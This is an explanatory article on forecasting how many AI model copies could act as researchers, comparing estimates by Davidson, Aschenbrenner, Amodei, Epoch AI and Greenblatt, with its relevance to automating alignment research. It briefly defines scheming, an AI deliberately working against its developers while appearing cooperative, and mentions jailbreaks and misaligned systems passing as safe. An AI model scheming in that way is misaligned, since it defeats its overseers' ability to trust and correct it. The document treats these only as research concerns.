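# Counting AI copies as human researchers in alignment work

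## What does it mean to count AI copies as researchers?

Counting AI copies as human researchers is a way of forecasting how much research AI could do. A forecaster estimates how many sessions of one AI model a company's chips could run at once, compares a session's output with a person's, and gives the result as a workforce, such as 300,000 workers, 100 million researchers, or a "country of geniuses". Such figures appear in forecasts of AI progress generally, but they matter especially in AI safety because several plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on AI systems doing much of the safety research.

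A copy, or instance, is one running session of an AI model. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. Any suitable group of chips can load these parameters and start a session without training the model again. A thousand such groups can run a thousand sessions of the same model, each with its own task and its own record of the work so far.

The number of copies a developer can run depends on its computing power, and a developer that has just trained a model has a great deal of it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *How quickly AI could transform the world* that training a model takes many times more computation than running it. The model learns from the equivalent of millions of days of experience, so a developer with enough chips to process all that material can afterwards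 use them to run an enormous number of copies.

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment concerns a system's motives, not its competence or morality. An aligned system might try to carry out a request and fail because it lacks the ability, or it might competently run a phishing attack for a scammer who asked for one.

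Much alignment work is experimental. A typical target is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Public benchmarks measure it, so a researcher can devise a training method, try it on a model, and check whether the sycophancy score improved and whether the model got worse at anything else. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents this kind of work on targets including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

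Conceptual work, such as deciding what counts as "scheming", has no score to improve. Scheming is roughly when an AI system deliberately works against its developers while appearing cooperative. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the word in 2023 for a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses a wider definition. No experiment can decide between the two definitions, but the choice determines what a test for scheming has to look for. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can check than about automating conceptual work. The main check on conceptual work is humans thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers comparatively weak.

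### Where the headline counts come from

The figure of 300,000 parallel copies is Davidson's estimate for GPT-4. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he had guessed that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run "maybe a million" copies of it, but added that he had not done the calculation and that the answer might be lower. In a second interview, Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), he said that OpenAI could run something like 300,000 copies in parallel if each produced ten words a second. He expected the chips that train GPT-5 to run 3 million copies of GPT-5, and the next generation to reach 30 million. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that compares several such estimates, quotes the passage.

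That first number is now very dated. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete around 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original run took. By Davidson's reasoning, that one site could run about 20 million copies of GPT-4. The count would differ for a newer model, since it depends on how much computing each copy needs.

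Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's alignment team, wrote in June 2024 that he expected a leading company could run "perhaps 100 million human-researcher-equivalents" by 2027. The figure appears in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. A human-researcher equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches what one human researcher does in the same period, so the figure measures output and does not directly count copies. Aschenbrenner estimated how much text the company's chips could generate in an hour, divided it by the amount he assumed a person thinks in an hour, and halved the result to leave chips free for experiments. He presented the calculation as a plausibility check and wrote that the exact numbers did not matter much.

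The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who used it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to sum up his definition of "powerful AI". The model he had in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The computing resources used to train it could run "millions of instances" of it, which he said matched the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In a footnote, he based the speed on AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20.

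Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Amodei's phrase and describes AI research effort growing by a further "millionfold human researcher equivalents" within a decade of overtaking that of all human researchers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, repeated Amodei's timetable in August 2025, writing that he still expected such a system to be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes Clark and disagrees, partly because Amodei's earlier projections had fallen short.

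The most recent figure, 50 million, comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. After repeating his definition of powerful AI, he asked readers to imagine "say, 50 million people", all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then asked what a national security adviser should worry about. He used the number in a thought experiment about danger and attached no estimate of research output to it. He also called the analogy imperfect, because the motives of AI systems could range from complete obedience to something quite alien.

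Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the passage on the day the essay appeared. A day later, Fortune (2026) paraphrased it as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. That is a much stronger claim, because 50 million laureates would have learned different things over their careers, whereas all copies of one model start from the same parameters.

### Number, speed and quality

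These phrases run together three quantities: how many copies work at once, how fast each one works, and how good its work is.

| Count | Number | Speed of each copy | Quality of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023, quoted in *Counting AGIs* | 300,000 | Ten words a second | That of GPT-4 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 100 million human-researcher equivalents | Already included in the number | An expert AI researcher |
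| Amodei, October 2024 | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| Amodei, January 2026 | 50 million | Ten actions for each human one | Far above any Nobel Prize winner |

Forecasters count human-equivalents by multiplying the number of AI copies by their speed relative to a human. *Counting AGIs* converts Amodei's millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed into "effectively hundreds of millions of human-equivalents". The result also depends on how fast the forecaster assumes a human works. Davidson's calculation, as *Counting AGIs* reconstructs it, treats ten tokens a second as one human (a token is a piece of a word, about three quarters of a word on average). Aschenbrenner used 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of that rate. At Aschenbrenner's rate, Davidson's 300,000 workers become 1.8 million on the same chips.

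It is easy to count speed twice when converting AI copies into human researchers. Aschenbrenner wrote that his automated researchers could go from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times if the company ran only 1 million of them. He relied on an estimate by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can replace k³ parallel copies with one copy that is k² times faster. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies, so 100 million copies become roughly 1 million fast ones. But Aschenbrenner got the 100 million by dividing total output by human output, so it already included the copies' speed. At 5 times human speed, 20 million copies would produce that output, and the same trade would leave about 160,000 fast ones. The error changes the number of copies by a factor of about six, but it does little damage to his argument, which depends only on the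 workforce being very large.

The trade also reduces total output, since one copy at 25 times the speed produces a fifth of what the 125 slower copies produced together. A developer might still accept it, because speed and number are useful for different things. For example, a million copies working at human speed produce as much text in a day as 10,000 copies working at 100 times human speed, and the two groups would take equally long on a problem that splits into a million separate pieces. But if a chain of reasoning would take one person 100 days, with every step building on the one before, a fast copy finishes it in a day, while the million slow copies still need 100 days.

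This multiplication does not account for quality. Davidson estimates that in 2023 OpenAI's chips could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each writing at least as quickly as a person. This did not give OpenAI 300,000 more researchers, because GPT-4 could not do a researcher's job. Aschenbrenner saw the problem and asked his readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an exceptionally productive OpenAI researcher, rather than 100 million junior software engineering interns. Dividing tokens by tokens does not support that substitution, which is a separate forecast about how capable the models will be. Amodei's definition raises the opposite difficulty. If a copy can solve a problem that no human can, it may not be equivalent to any number of human researchers.

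### Why the count matters for alignment

According to Transformer, OpenAI once had a team called Superalignment that aimed to build an artificial system that could study and direct other AIs as well as the team and its peers could. The team collapsed, but the idea of handing alignment research to AI remains. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the plan in stages. Developers first build agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. These agents can do experimental alignment work such as writing code, running experiments and designing evaluations, and the developers confirm that they are not scheming. The agents then help to build a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents, and gradually take over more of the research. Once agents outperform humans at all relevant tasks, the developers give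 them primary responsibility for the research.

The plan has to work quickly because models already help develop their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examines whether they can help alignment researchers in the same way. If they cannot, faster development will leave the people responsible for safety less time to prepare for each generation of models. Aschenbrenner thought AI could go from human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, so any alignment research the stronger systems require would have to be done in that time.

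Running many AI copies seems to solve the shortage of alignment researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers worldwide. If a million copies each matched one such researcher, they would do about 83,000 researcher-years of work in a month, which would take those 300 people more than 270 years.

Counting AI copies as researchers doesn't establish whether their work is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* mainly argues that the staged plan could convince developers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the research. The count also doesn't establish how much sooner a million copies would solve an alignment problem.

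Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who popularized the large counts, expected progress to increase by much less than the number of researchers. Amodei compared adding intelligence to adding pilots to an air force, which helps little once there are no more planes to fly, and noted that scientists often have to run experiments one after another. He guessed that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. Aschenbrenner assumed a million times more research effort and predicted that AI progress would be about ten times faster, an estimate he called conservative. He expected the computing power available for experiments to be the main limit.

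A tenfold speedup would cut a ten-year alignment problem to one year, about as long as Aschenbrenner's interval lasts. But Aschenbrenner was estimating progress in making AI algorithms more efficient, and Amodei was writing about biology. Neither derived his figure from alignment research, where part of the work is conceptual and has no agreed measure of progress.

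## How is the number of copies worked out?

Forecasters usually count AI workers by dividing a company's daily AI output by the amount that matches one person's day of work. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses this method to estimate about 7 million "digital workers" for OpenAI. Each digital worker matches one person working an eight-hour day, so a digital worker may correspond to several AI copies or only part of one.

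### OpenAI's daily output

Epoch AI measured OpenAI's output in tokens and estimated the daily total from both hardware and usage. For the hardware estimate, it used press reports to put OpenAI's computing power at about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. About 44% of this, equal to 480,000 H100s, went to inference, which means running trained models. Chips run far below their top speed during inference, and Epoch assumed they would reach 5% to 30% of it. This gave a total of about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day.

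GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needs about two operations per token for every parameter it uses. OpenAI has not published the number of parameters, so Epoch guessed 50 to 300 billion. Each token then requires 100 to 600 billion operations, and the chips could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

For the usage estimate, Epoch started from the 2.6 billion messages ChatGPT handled daily in June 2025 and projected about 4 billion by September. It assumed 4,000 tokens a message and added a quarter for outside software that calls OpenAI's models directly, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day, so 19 trillion is at least plausible for a company of OpenAI's size.

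### From tokens to workers

Epoch discussed three ways to turn this capacity into a number of workers.

| Method | OpenAI's capacity per day | One worker's day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | About 80 million |
| Matched tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain comparison | 10^25 operations | 8.6 × 10^19 operations | About 116,000 |

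The thinking-speed method treats a model's tokens as thoughts. People think much more than they say or write, so Epoch used an estimated thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The result depends heavily on that speed. At Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute, the same 19 trillion tokens would count as nearly 400 million workers. The method also assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, which Epoch warned might not be true.

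The task method avoids that assumption by estimating how many tokens a model needs to finish a job. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, gives models software tasks and compares each task with the time a human programmer needs for it, which is typically an hour for a task like debugging a program. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour's worth of human work on these tasks, and multiplied that by eight to get a workday. The result is 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the thinking-speed method gives.

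That ratio varies with the job. Epoch pointed out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, so a count based on translation would be much higher than one based on debugging. Epoch therefore combined the thinking-speed and task methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the task method's range and well below the "tens of millions" in the article's one-line summary.

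The brain comparison is older and does not use tokens. It assumes the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and divides the chips' operations per second by that figure. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 a second, enough for roughly 116,000 brains, or 100,000 in round numbers. Epoch's median is 60 to 70 times higher.

Working hours explain part of that gap. Chips can run around the clock, covering three eight-hour shifts, so 116,000 brains' worth of computing would cover about 350,000 full-time jobs. Much of the rest could come from the estimate of the brain's computing speed, which is very uncertain. If the brain performed 10^14 operations a second, the count would be ten times higher. A more basic problem is that the method ignores what the model can do, so it would give the same number of workers for GPT-5 as for a much worse model running on the same chips.

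### What the 7 million covers

Epoch's estimate applies only to tasks that AI could already do. It does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million human employees in 2025, because their jobs included tasks that GPT-5 could not complete with any amount of computation. OpenAI would also have had to stop serving ChatGPT users to assign all 7 million AI workers to other tasks, because most of the 19 trillion tokens were answers to those users.

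The restriction to tasks AI can do matters a great deal for alignment research. METR's tasks are software tasks, so they give some indication of how many tokens it takes to code an experiment, but not of how many it takes to decide what "scheming" should mean, or whether any number would be enough. Still, even a small fraction of 7 million would be a large research staff. Epoch put the total number of employees at the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and not all of them are researchers.

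The estimate also depends on which tokens a forecaster counts. At each step of a long task, an agent sends the model its record of the work so far, and the model reads it again. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Most of the agents' tokens were material they had already seen. Systems can store the results of earlier reading, so rereading takes much less computation than writing.

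Figures from an earlier METR experiment, quoted in Milkweed's *Compute as People*, illustrate how much this could change a count. In an average eight-hour run on machine learning research tasks, an agent read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000. If one such run were worth one day of human work, dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by everything the agent read and wrote would give about 640,000 workers, while dividing by only what it wrote would give about 38 million. Neither is a serious estimate, since an agent may achieve more or less in eight hours than a person does. But the sixtyfold difference comes entirely from the choice of which tokens to count.

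Milkweed estimated the number from prices instead. On software tasks that models could already solve, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human labour. That is roughly $6 an hour, or half the hourly price of renting an H100 from Amazon, so one H100 could do the work of two people while it ran. Milkweed assumed the world had 4 million H100s' worth of chips at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of 8 million people if all the chips were used only for inference.

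Those workers run around the clock, so they equal 24 million people working eight-hour days, or six for each H100. Epoch's median works out to about 15 for each H100 that OpenAI used for inference. The two figures are surprisingly close, given that the top of Epoch's interval is 750 times the bottom. However, both rely on METR's software tasks, so their agreement is little evidence about other kinds of work.

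### Why training a model leaves room for many copies

Epoch estimated what existing chips could do with an existing model, but people have used an older argument to predict how many copies a company could run of a model not yet built. Greenblatt's *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* cites versions by Holden Karnofsky, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. These imply tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents when AI first outperforms top experts.

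The argument starts from the cost of training. Training a model on one token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, because the training process also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. The computation used to train a model on D tokens could therefore generate about 3D tokens. If training took T seconds, the same chips could generate 3D/T tokens every second. Dividing by s, the number of tokens each copy writes per second, gives the number of copies:

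copies = 3D / (T × s)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The chips could then generate about 3.5 million tokens a second. If each copy generates ten tokens a second, that is enough for about 350,000 copies, close to Davidson's figure of 300,000 for GPT-4.

Model size does not appear in the formula because two effects cancel out. A larger model needs more computation for each token it writes, but it also needed proportionally more chips to train in the same time.

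However, larger models generally need more training data, which raises the number of copies. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, training takes 100 times the computation. To finish in the same 100 days, the developer needs 100 times as many chips of the same kind. Those chips can run ten times as many copies of the new model as the old chips could of the old one. Davidson also forecasts a tenfold increase in the number of copies with each generation.

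The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, but they are usually less efficient at running it. During training, a chip can process many tokens at once. When a model writes, each new token depends on the one before, and the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by operations per second.

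The argument also depends on models needing enormous amounts of training data. If a developer could train an equally good model on a hundredth of the text, it would need a hundredth of the chips for training, and those chips could run only a hundredth as many copies. The developer could still buy or rent more chips to run more copies.

### Why there may be few expert-level copies at first

To convert the number of copies from the training argument into a number of researchers, a forecaster has to assume that one copy, writing at an ordinary speed, does about as much work as one researcher. Greenblatt argues that this assumption may be wrong for the first AI systems that match top human experts.

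A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each one, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Greenblatt's example was o3, an OpenAI model that appeared to gain a lot from this. A developer might therefore reach expert level by using a lot of computation on every task, some time before it has a model that can do the same work with much less. Doing one expert's work would then take computing power that could have run many ordinary copies.

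Greenblatt illustrated this with a rough calculation, supposing that such systems arrive in about three years:

- OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years.
- A top human expert costs $300 an hour. Greenblatt supposed that the AI would at first cost ten times as much for the same work, or $3,000 an hour, so the budget would pay for 5,000 experts' worth of work at any moment.
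- AI can work all week, which is about four times as long as a person does. That makes 20,000 human equivalents.

The number of copies depends almost entirely on the price of an hour's work. If AI cost the same as the human expert, the same budget would pay for 200,000 human equivalents. At the $6 an hour that Milkweed estimated for software tasks, it would pay for 10 million. Greenblatt's count is compatible with the counts in the millions because they concern different work. Models are cheap to use for tasks they already do well but may be very expensive for tasks at the limit of their ability.

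Greenblatt did not expect the shortage to last. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained about a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper and perhaps as capable overall. That is roughly a twentyfold improvement per year, and Greenblatt expected AI to speed up further improvements. If the number of human equivalents grew 50-fold in a year, it would rise from 20,000 to a million.

More recent price data fit that fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If spending also tripled each year, as Greenblatt assumed, the number of human equivalents would grow 39-fold in one year, to 780,000.

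In a later comment, Greenblatt suggested that the shortage might last three months or less. At 39-fold annual growth, the number would only rise from 20,000 to 50,000 in three months. The shorter period is plausible only if AI research becomes much faster, as Greenblatt expected it would once AI could do the work of top researchers.

Another commenter asked whether such a brief shortage would matter. Greenblatt thought it could, because by the time a company can run millions of expert-level AI workers, it can also run a smaller number of systems that are far better than any expert and could be more dangerous. The people responsible for safety might then never have a period when expert-level help is plentiful and nothing more capable exists.

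The same discussion raised a general problem with human equivalents. No single number would describe an AI system that was 10% better than people at step-by-step conceptual work and 1,000% better at work that can run in parallel. Greenblatt agreed that the number would differ from field to field, but argued that such a number still works as a minimum once AI is at least as good as top experts at almost everything, though not necessarily before.

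### How much of the hardware research copies would get

The training argument assumes that all the training chips would be used to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that the company would then have no chips left to train its next model. As a very rough guess, the article suggests that AI companies use 60% of their computing power to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Chips that run AI researchers cannot run experiments at the same time, and the article treats experiments as the main limit on AI research. It concludes that a company should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best human researchers.

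That conclusion is too strong, because a researcher does more than come up with ideas. A copy that writes code or finds a mistake in an experiment before it starts can save time and chips even if its ideas are ordinary. But the objection does rule out giving every chip to the copies. The next section covers how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow research.

Research copies may need only a small share of a company's computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will use 6% of its computing power to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Most of them would run on specialized inference chips. The scenario assumes large gains in efficiency by then. If OpenAI had set aside 6% of its computing power in 2025, Epoch's figure of 7 million workers would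 have fallen to slightly under 1 million.

Alignment research also competes for chips with customers, who would pay to use them. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### Estimates from 2026

Epoch researchers published a new estimate in October 2026, this time for chips worldwide. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started with high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They used projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, the industry could build. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once, counting each continuously running copy as one agent.

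Epoch AI's result is 33 million to 171 million copies of a leading model. A copy can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye equated the copies with 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient Chinese model, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. Delays in building data centres could mean these numbers are reached later.

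The new estimate measures something different from the 2025 figure of 7 million. Li and Bye compared hours without estimating how much a copy gets done in an hour, though they noted that agents can work much faster than people and that their work varies in quality. Their figures are closer to a count of agent-workdays than of human-researcher equivalents. A later section compares agent-workdays with other measures.

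How many copies can run at once depends on how fast each copy has to be. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, measures how many agents a system can run while keeping each one above a set speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the set speeds range from 20 to 180 tokens a second.

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the ability to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Forecasters who scale an old count by the growth in raw computing power would therefore underestimate the number of copies.

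A single company would have only a fraction of the worldwide total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If one company had a tenth of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate and used 6% of it for research, the share in the AI 2027 forecast, it could run about 200,000 to 1 million copies of a leading model at once. Those copies would work as many hours as roughly 830,000 to 4.3 million full-time employees.

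## How much faster does research go when researchers are multiplied?

A company that runs 200,000 copies of a model as researchers will not make progress 200,000 times faster than one researcher would. Economists have a standard equation for how the pace of technological progress depends on the number of researchers, and most forecasts of automated AI research use some version of it. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI research as:

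rate of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example: better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On that measure, A rose 700-fold. R is the research effort at a given moment, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology:

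growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β

The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how much the growth rate rises when more researchers work at once. Doubling the growth rate takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5.

### Duplicated work and harder ideas

People often confuse λ with β because both describe diminishing returns. λ applies to researchers working at the same time. Ten teams that start on the same morning may try some of the same ideas before they hear one another's results, so they achieve less than ten times as much as one team. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

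β concerns the passage of time. Even a researcher who never repeats anyone's work will find that ideas get harder to find, because the easy ones have gone. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make those discoveries a second time.

Suppose a company multiplies its researchers by 50 and then keeps the number fixed. If λ is 0.4, the growth rate immediately rises 4.8-fold, since 50^0.4 is about 4.8. The growth rate then falls as A rises, and it falls faster when β is larger. If β is 0.25, the growth rate returns to its old level only after the technology has improved about 520-fold, but if β is 2.4, it does so before the technology has doubled.

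The size of the jump is very sensitive to λ when the number of researchers rises a lot:

| Researchers multiplied by | Speedup at λ = 0.4 | Speedup at λ = 0.6 | Speedup at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 63 | 126 |
| 1 million | 250 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The choice of λ hardly matters for a company that doubles its staff, but it changes the estimated speedup by a factor of about 60 when the increase is a million-fold. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup from a million times more research effort corresponds to a λ of about 0.17, much lower than any value in the table, though his figure also allows for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

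The exponent λ applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed, because working faster does not duplicate anyone's effort. At λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers therefore speeds up research as much as making the existing researchers 4.8 times faster.

### Where the values of λ come from

Published values mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.75, and very little evidence supports any of them. Forethought uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and admits in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence about the number. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it uses 0.75 for technology across the whole economy. Online discussions have used 0.4 as a harsh penalty, apparently taken from studies of software engineering.

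Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could automate the economy had a parallelization setting of 0.7, where a lower value means a larger penalty for parallel work. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a comment on that model, found that lowering the setting to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years under Davidson's best-guess assumptions. A reply put the delay at two or three years under other assumptions.

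The value of λ is hard to estimate from historical data, which mainly determine the ratio of λ to β. In the equation, steady technological growth equals the growth in researchers multiplied by λ/β. Forethought assumes that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1.25%, which makes λ/β about 0.31. A λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4 fits those figures, but so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 1.28. Yet a sudden 50-fold increase in researchers would speed up progress 19-fold under the first pair and 4.8-fold under the second. Tadepalli finds the same problem in data on AI progress.

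λ may also vary with team size. If it were 0.4 for every team, a laboratory with 1,000 average researchers would progress only as fast as one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed, which is hard to believe. A λ of 0.4 is much easier to believe for just the step from 100 researchers to 1,000, where it implies that the laboratory becomes 2.5 times faster. λ could fall as a team grows because the team hands out the most separable tasks first. Forethought raises this possibility and credits it to the economist Phil Trammell. If it is right, a value measured in human laboratories would overstate the benefit of going from thousands of copies to millions.

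Forecasters also apply the exponent to different things. In Tadepalli's equation, λ applies to research effort as a whole. In Forethought's worked example, it applies only to the number of people or copies, and a second exponent, α, reflects how much their labour matters relative to the computing power used for experiments. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the combined exponent for multiplying researchers without adding chips is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A forecaster who uses 0.3 and one who uses 0.6 may therefore agree about how much work is duplicated.

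Forethought used this formula to estimate what would happen if a company replaced each researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster (30^0.3). Having them think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times faster (30^0.5), because only the limit on experiments reduces the benefit of extra speed. Together they give a speedup of about 15. If the company instead got the same 900-fold increase in labour entirely from extra copies at human speed, the formula would give a speedup of only 7.7.

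### Greenblatt's slow, normal and automated companies

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt used a thought experiment to try to estimate the speedup without relying on a value of λ. The experiment, which Forethought credits to Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland, compares three imaginary AI companies with the same total computation.

| Company | Researchers | Speed of each | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | One-fiftieth of normal | Nobody above the median |
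| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Normal | A realistic mix |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 times normal | All world-class |

SlowCorp's position is like having one week to use the computation that NormalCorp uses in a year. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match what SlowCorp achieved. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar change, with a larger increase in staff. Greenblatt therefore expected AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times.

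The argument assumes that gaining researchers, speed and ability helps about as much as losing them hurts. Greenblatt defended this by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose best researchers are only as good as the median human one. To them, an ordinary human company would look much like AutomatedCorp. If they argued that faster and better researchers would barely help, they would be wrong about human companies. Someone who makes the same argument about AutomatedCorp needs to explain why returns would drop sharply at the human level in particular.

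Forethought's formula gives similar numbers. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, SlowCorp would progress about 11 times more slowly than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 23 times faster, before accounting for differences in ability. The match is not strong evidence, since the values in the formula are guesses too. But the formula does separate the effects of number and speed, with the 50-fold increase in copies contributing a factor of 3.2 and the 50-fold increase in speed a factor of 7.1.

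One of the critics' objections to the comparison was that companies already divide their money between staff and chips so that a little more spending on either helps equally. Losing most of the staff would then badly unbalance a company, while adding staff without chips would soon stop helping. Greenblatt doubted that this made much difference, because the computation used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, so there was no narrow range in which staff and chips were in balance. Companies also can't correct an imbalance by paying for people who think much faster.

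A second objection concerned SlowCorp, which has 625,000 H100s per researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary training run. It would do terribly because its methods suit a company with many more people per chip. If SlowCorp had always worked under those limits, it would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. The fair comparison is with this adapted SlowCorp, and hardly anyone has useful intuitions about how well it would do. This weakens the argument considerably, because the estimate depends on guessing SlowCorp's performance.

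Another critic accepted the comparison but thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one, because 1,000 groups of AI researchers might each find the same 20 insights. One reply was that AutomatedCorp's copies are also much faster and more capable. Even at λ = 0.4, where the extra copies are equivalent to only a 4.8-fold increase in speed, the copies think 50 times faster.

### When labour grows but experiment compute does not

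Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times faster, giving the company 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, the company had enough extra chips to run the copies, and its computing power for experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

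The researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, and most named how long experiments take to run as the main limit. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. But they thought the copies could get more from each experiment by designing it better, catching subtle mistakes and stopping it early if it was not working. Small experiments would gain the most, since their code often takes longer to write than to run.

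Their range corresponds to an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44 on total labour, including the increase in speed. The survey was informal and covered five people the interviewers already knew. Forethought thinks their views are most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews were in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research, so the participants had little experience working with anything like these copies.

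How much a shortage of chips holds back research depends on how well labour can replace computation. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company can keep speeding up its research by adding researchers, even with a fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1, progress approaches a maximum speed, and further researchers add almost nothing.

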